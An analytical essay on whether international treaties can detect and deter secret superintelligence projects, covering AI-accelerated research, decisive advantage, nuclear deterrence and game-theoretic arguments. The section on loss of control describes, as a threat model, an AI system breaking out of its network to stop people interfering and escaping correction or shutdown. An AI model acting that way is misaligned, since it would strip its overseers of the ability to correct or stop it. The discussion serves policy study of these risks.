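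Their reply about visibility also does not answer Arnold's objection. MAIM may be safer than a race with no rules, but governments would still have to decide whether to attack based on poor information. A treaty would give them better information, because inspectors can look for missing chips and unregistered data centres, which are easier to recognise than progress toward superintelligence. MIRI likewise recommends basing deterrence on chip factories and large concentrations of chips. Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a way to enforce a treaty than as a substitute for one. It still requires a known target, so it would not help if a recount showed that 10,000 chips were missing and nobody knew where they were.

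### When governments agree on the facts

Better evidence may not make governments respond faster or more wisely. Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* during the 2025 attacks on Iran. He supports an international agency that would inspect the largest data centres and that all sides would trust to report the facts. The IAEA already came close to this for nuclear technology, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but as he wrote, "Bombs are still falling." The inspectors' findings on how much uranium Iran had enriched did not settle what other governments should do about a country that seemed to think nuclear weapons might make it safer.

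The United States and Israel apparently still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder to verify than enrichment. Brundage calls this the last mile, and he expects similar problems with AI. Inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centres, but they might not be able to tell whether a company had disabled a safety feature that was slowing its attempt to automate AI research. Governments that agreed on every chip count could still disagree about whether a rival was making a bid for dominance, and so about whether to respond with a formal complaint or a cyberattack.

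## Could AI gains be too fast or too decisive for detection to deter?

The case for timely detection assumes that a forbidden AI project takes months or years, and that other governments can still punish the violator when they find out. Critics doubt both assumptions. Once AI does AI research, the last steps of a project might take less time than detection and response. The finished system might make its owner too powerful to punish, or it might escape the owner's control, in which case punishing the owner would not undo the damage. A government could also leave the treaty and race openly, leaving inspectors nothing secret to find. Critics often raise these problems together, but each needs a different solution, and solving one can make another worse.

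### AI that speeds up AI research

In his essay on Iran, Brundage wrote that with AI, some "very specific but important change" could take hours, minutes or even seconds. He thought this plausible but not self-evident, and added that the most dangerous activities might take months or more. A change that takes hours or less would have to build on something that already exists. A company could switch off a safety feature in seconds, but it could not train a large model that quickly. Inspectors can't catch such a fast change, so a treaty would have to keep governments further from being able to make it, as the Iran agreement did by limiting the stock of uranium.

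Most worries about speed concern recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor, which then designs the next one. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, a leading developer, reports that the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted, and that a typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also regularly tests how much a model can speed up a small training program. The best speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in less than a year. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

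Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent of it, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

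Claude seems weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model in April 2026 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

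In September, with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to publish regular figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 percent early in the year, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). It worked with people on more than 90 percent, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. These figures describe who does the research, and they can rise quickly without AI itself improving much faster. Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

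### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code, and the median guess in a survey of 130 research staff was that AI had quadrupled their output. If overall research was still less than twice as fast, something else was holding it back. Under Amdahl's law, when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts account for more of the total time. Anthropic had already found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Experiments are probably harder to speed up than review, because they need chips and take time to run however quickly someone sets them up.

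Nobody has measured how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research guesses about five times. Redwood thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times, and it takes Anthropic's own estimate to be around forty, which it considers far too high.

These estimates can be extended in two simple ways. If part of the work never speeds up, then

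*speed-up of progress = 1 / (1 − s + s/a)*

where *s* is the share of the work that researchers can do faster and *a* is how many times faster they do it. Alternatively, fast researchers might find ways to learn more from the same experiments, so that progress speeds up by *a^k*, with no upper limit. The table chooses *s* and *k* to fit each estimate.

| Researchers' speed-up that doubles progress | Most that progress can speed up, with a fixed bottleneck | Progress if researchers work 100 times faster, without one |
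|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 2.7 times | 7.3 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 2.3 times | 4.6 times |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |

The difference can decide whether a treaty works. If a forbidden project needs twelve months, detection takes six months on average, and a response takes three, the other parties have a 78 percent chance of catching it in time. That chance falls to 39 percent if the whole project goes twice as fast, and to zero if it goes four times as fast. A fixed bottleneck would leave some chance of catching it even if researchers were infinitely fast, but detection would be useless under two of the three estimates if there were no bottleneck.

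However, these estimates are for companies with very large numbers of chips. A hidden project has few, and it would have to divide them between running its AI researchers and running their experiments. The AI Futures Project's scenario allows two months for the last step to superintelligence. Extrapolating from the group's estimate of how much a shortage of chips slows research suggests that this step would take around twenty months, or perhaps only ten, for a project with a twentieth of a large developer's chips. If so, fast AI progress is much more dangerous when a government can use all its chips, which it usually can't do while hiding.

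Even in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which AI builds its own successors, the pace still depends on the available computing power and how efficiently AI learns to use it. Efficiency is the weak point in the argument from scarce chips, because a secret project that found a much more efficient method would need far fewer of them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, partly because outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. A careful verifier therefore can't assume that chips are a fixed bottleneck. Governments could at least require every large developer to report figures like Anthropic's, and shorten their estimates of breakout time as the figures rise.

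### A lead too large to punish

A country's first nuclear bomb does not disarm its rivals. North Korea has had bombs for about twenty years, and other governments can still impose sanctions on it and defend themselves against it. If inspectors catch a nuclear cheat a few weeks too late, other governments can still punish it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI might give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world. Whether a project gets such a lead depends mainly on how its head start compares with the time AI needs to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the leader is six months ahead and the change takes two weeks, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If the change takes twenty years, rivals can copy the leader's methods and keep up. The United States did not try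 to rule the world when it alone had nuclear weapons, but Bostrom thought an AI system might lack the doubts and internal divisions that hold governments back.

Others have since made the argument about states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the winner would gain so much and the loser lose so much that Washington and Beijing would both race even if they thought the technology might kill everyone, a situation it calls the "suicide region".

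If these writers are right, a violator that finishes its project escapes the penalty. Katzke and Futerman, who are critics of racing, point out that for this to happen, AI would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to catch up or intervene, and also overcome those rivals' nuclear weapons.

### Would nuclear retaliation survive?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear retaliation would still be possible against the owner of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. He argues that to escape retaliation, the owner would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence against them. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers that the American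 research organisation RAND published that September.

Finding every nuclear-armed submarine would be hard even with AI, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explained in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for vessels that make almost no sound, and water blocks radar. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could add decoys and play recordings of submarines underwater. The attacker would have to find every submarine because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

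Suppose a rival has six submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11 percent. (They may not be independent, since a new method of finding submarines might work on all six or on none.) Few leaders would accept such odds, and they would also have to trust an untested estimate, because no one can rehearse a first strike against the actual target.

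A perfect defence looks even harder. Fearon points out that a government facing a rival with much better missile defences could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the rival's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. It could also keep its command systems off outside networks so AI could not hack them, and choose routes of attack at random so AI could not predict them.

New capability also takes time to become military power. An AI system might design a brilliant drone swarm, but someone still has to build the factories, train the troops and make thousands of small decisions. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, expects armies and economies to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. The delay would give rivals time to punish or imitate the violator, but it wouldn't help inspectors much, because by then the violator could have copied the model and hidden it. Cyberattacks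 also need far less equipment than drones, and Fearon accepts that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's communications could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a while.

These are strong reasons to doubt that the first country to build superintelligence could safely conquer another nuclear power, but they don't show that other countries could still make it regret breaking the treaty. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but hardly anyone would believe a threat to use them over a training run. A country whose economy was growing much faster than everyone else's might also care little about sanctions. The penalty for cheating could therefore become much smaller, though it wouldn't disappear. Countries that have no nuclear weapons, and no ally willing to use them on their behalf, would also find little reassurance in this argument.

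Winter-Levy also thinks dangerous periods are possible, depending on whether AI improves faster than governments adapt their nuclear forces. If one side suddenly learned to get much more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, the other might not know it needed to adapt.

A false belief in a decisive lead could be almost as harmful as a real lead. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect AI to do. A government that wrongly thinks the winner will rule the world has as much reason to cheat as one that is right, and its rivals have as much reason to attack first. He advises the United States not to oversell the military potential of AGI, though he admits that companies looking for investors have strong reasons to oversell it.

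The uncertainty can also discourage cheating. In the collection's paper on arms control, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the leading countries to reach each milestone close together, with the one in front unsure how large its lead is or how long it will last. A government that can't tell whether it is winning has less reason to cheat in the hope of victory. But their main example is China's rapid progress in an open competition. Under a treaty that held everyone else back, a cheater might expect to keep its lead for longer.

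### Harm that no penalty can repair

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. In his paper for the RAND collection, Brundage explains how a well-intentioned developer could lose control. It is getting easier to build systems that can identify what people want, but harder to make sure that they pursue it. A system with a harmless-looking goal might break out of its computer network to stop people from interfering with its work. Anthropic adds that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could get worse as models build their successors, until nobody understands it.

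If such a system escaped, sanctions on its builder would not bring it back. The threat of sanctions could still deter the builder beforehand, just as the threat of prison can deter murder. But each failure of deterrence would do much more harm. Nitze's standard for missile treaties allowed verifiers to miss small violations, but if one hidden project could cause a global catastrophe, completing it would be a large violation.

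Even a low annual risk adds up. If a treaty works well enough that each year there is only a 1 percent chance that somebody completes a forbidden system, the chance over thirty years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent. That is still a high risk, but whether it is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. If several companies would otherwise build such systems within a few years, the treaty would be a great improvement.

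The danger of an AI system escaping might itself deter governments from cheating, since it would threaten the builder as much as anyone else, but only if they believe in the danger. If ten governments estimate the risk and nine find it unacceptable, the tenth is the most likely to cheat, and it may find the risk acceptable only because its estimate is the most mistaken. Its confidence would also make it harder to deter, because it would expect to get the full gain from cheating.

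When the harm would be irreversible, governments have to stop a project before the system becomes dangerous. They can't make up for slow action with a harsher penalty, as they can with most violations. Nobody knows exactly when a system will become dangerous, so the safest course is to set the deadline early, for example at the start of a forbidden training run, but this leaves inspectors much less time.

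### Racing in the open

Better inspectors make no difference against a government that leaves the treaty openly, so deterrence then depends entirely on how other governments respond. The cases of Iran and North Korea showed that other governments may watch a breakout for years without stopping it.

In the RAND collection, Brundage proposes penalties for withdrawal itself. Countries that accepted verification would get advanced chips, and suppliers could switch the chips off remotely if a country left. He recommends penalties ranging from trade restrictions to, in extreme cases, military action, each with a clear trigger. He also thinks China may make more of the world's chips over time, and says that two separate supply chains would make both tracking and agreement harder.

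The other parties could also start racing again. If their chips are still in place, the country that left is ahead only by the time its rivals need to restart, plus any head start it gained in secret. For example, if it worked in secret for six weeks before announcing its withdrawal, and its rivals then need two weeks to restart, it is eight weeks ahead. The rivals can probably catch up or intervene if the final stretch to superintelligence takes two years, but if it takes two months, the leader finishes about when they begin.

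If countries can restart AI development quickly after a violation, they can stop the violator from getting far enough ahead to dominate them. But the resulting race would make losing control of AI more likely. Removing most of the chips would slow everyone down, so treaty designers have to decide which danger worries them more. If it is loss of control, they should want nobody to be able to restart quickly, including the victims of a violation.

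### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman try to turn the argument for racing against itself. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. In that case, they argue, a country that tries to build it faces three dangers:

- Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. They might steal the results, which would end the lead, or attack before the project was finished.
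- A sudden leap in capability would leave little time to learn how to control the system, which would be powerful enough to defeat its own builder.
- Even a controlled system would give a few people overwhelming power inside their own country. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

If the chance of avoiding each danger were 80 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of avoiding all three would be 51 percent.

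Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the probability that the other country is holding back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Even quite poor verification could then support a treaty, because it would only have to reassure each side that the other was probably complying.

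The result depends heavily on the 2. If racing alone is worth *W*, the condition becomes

*q > 1 / (11 − W)*

If *W* is 9, a country needs to be at least 50 percent confident that the other will hold back before it makes sense to do the same. At 10, a country that is certain of the other's restraint does equally well by racing or holding back, and above 10 it prefers to race whatever the other does. Gan's model of a pause is an example of this last case, because secretly getting ahead is worth more than mutual restraint. Detection then has to deter cheating as well as reassure each country that the other is complying.

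Katzke and Futerman keep *W* low by assuming that governments mainly want to survive. With a 51 percent chance of success and a payoff of zero for failure, *W* stays below 10 unless victory is worth almost twice as much as mutual restraint. A government that only wants safety might not value victory that highly, but an ambitious one could. The third danger, overwhelming power at home, is also a danger only to some people, and a leader who wants that power might see it as a benefit of winning.

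Their own example shows how a cautious government could still decide to race. The United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence, so building it carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence first, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. A treaty would have to reduce the chance of China building it first from 20 percent to below 10 percent to change that decision. The example is very close to the Lowy Institute's "suicide region". In a trust dilemma, mutual racing and mutual restraint can both be stable, so the two arguments may describe the same situation with different expectations about the other side.

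Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about enforcement and detection. They expect the fear of conflict to make strong enforcement mostly unnecessary, and they think a superintelligence project would need data centres too big to hide. They acknowledge that distributed training or more efficient methods could change this, and both have advanced since they wrote. Their argument still weakens the claim that a decisive advantage makes cooperation impossible, because a larger and more sudden advantage gives rivals more reason to interfere and leaves the winner less time to make its system safe.

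### Whether arms control fits AI

The editors of the RAND collection say its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Vaynman and Volpe make the fullest argument, placing AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, and both sectors use it everywhere. To check a limit on military AI, inspectors would have to see so much of a country's code and data that no government would let them in. Nuclear power stations are easier to open to inspectors because they reveal little about a country's armed forces.

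Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that the leading countries and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or digital markings. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to get its technology. This might help with AI-guided weapons, but it would do little about a secret attempt to build superintelligence, since a cheater could leave the markings off.

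Katzke and Futerman use Vaynman and Volpe's earlier research to reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They agree that a treaty on all AI would fail, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would look different from ordinary AI work and that no economy would depend on it yet. This distinction seems right for a limit on very large training runs, because an inspector can measure a run without knowing whether its purpose is military or commercial. It becomes less useful as the dangerous work gets smaller and looks more like ordinary research. Brundage also thinks verification could work for the most advanced systems, and he supports inspections modelled on the IAEA's, so the authors agree less than the editors suggest.

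Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is a long period when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. She argues that fast, visible progress toward AGI could therefore be safer than slow progress, and that AGI might even help governments predict each other's reactions. Brundage thinks speed makes companies cut corners on safety. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI in fifteen to thirty years, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. But Kreps's point about uncertainty doesn't depend on her dates, and it supports sharing information under a treaty as much as it supports racing.

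The country in the lead may also not want to join a treaty. Daley thinks monitoring appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that expects to fall behind would welcome warning of its rival's progress, but a leader that expects to win would only give up some of its advantage by accepting monitoring. This is a serious problem for the United States and China, because the American lead gives the United States a reason to refuse just when China most wants an agreement.

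But a leader may also be afraid of what it is building. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, says it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also warns that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that anyone who quietly continues during a pause could take the lead. Anthropic's statement doesn't bind its government, and the company would give up little unless the others agreed. Still, the statement suggests that Daley's condition is too strict when the leader fears losing control of its AI as much as losing the race.

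### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Researchers could investigate some of these disputed facts now. Companies could test whether researchers must work five or forty times faster to double AI progress, and they could measure how much a shortage of chips slows AI research. Others will stay uncertain until it is too late to use them. Nobody can run a full test of a disarming nuclear strike, and success in controlling today's models doesn't prove that developers could control a much more capable one.

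Better facts would not settle how much risk to take. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb when there was some concern that a test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. A government that agreed with him could accept every number in their example about China and still decide differently. Suppose it faces a 10 percent risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent risk of Chinese domination if it doesn't. It would build if it thought the two outcomes were equally bad, but hold back if it thought extinction was more than twice as bad.
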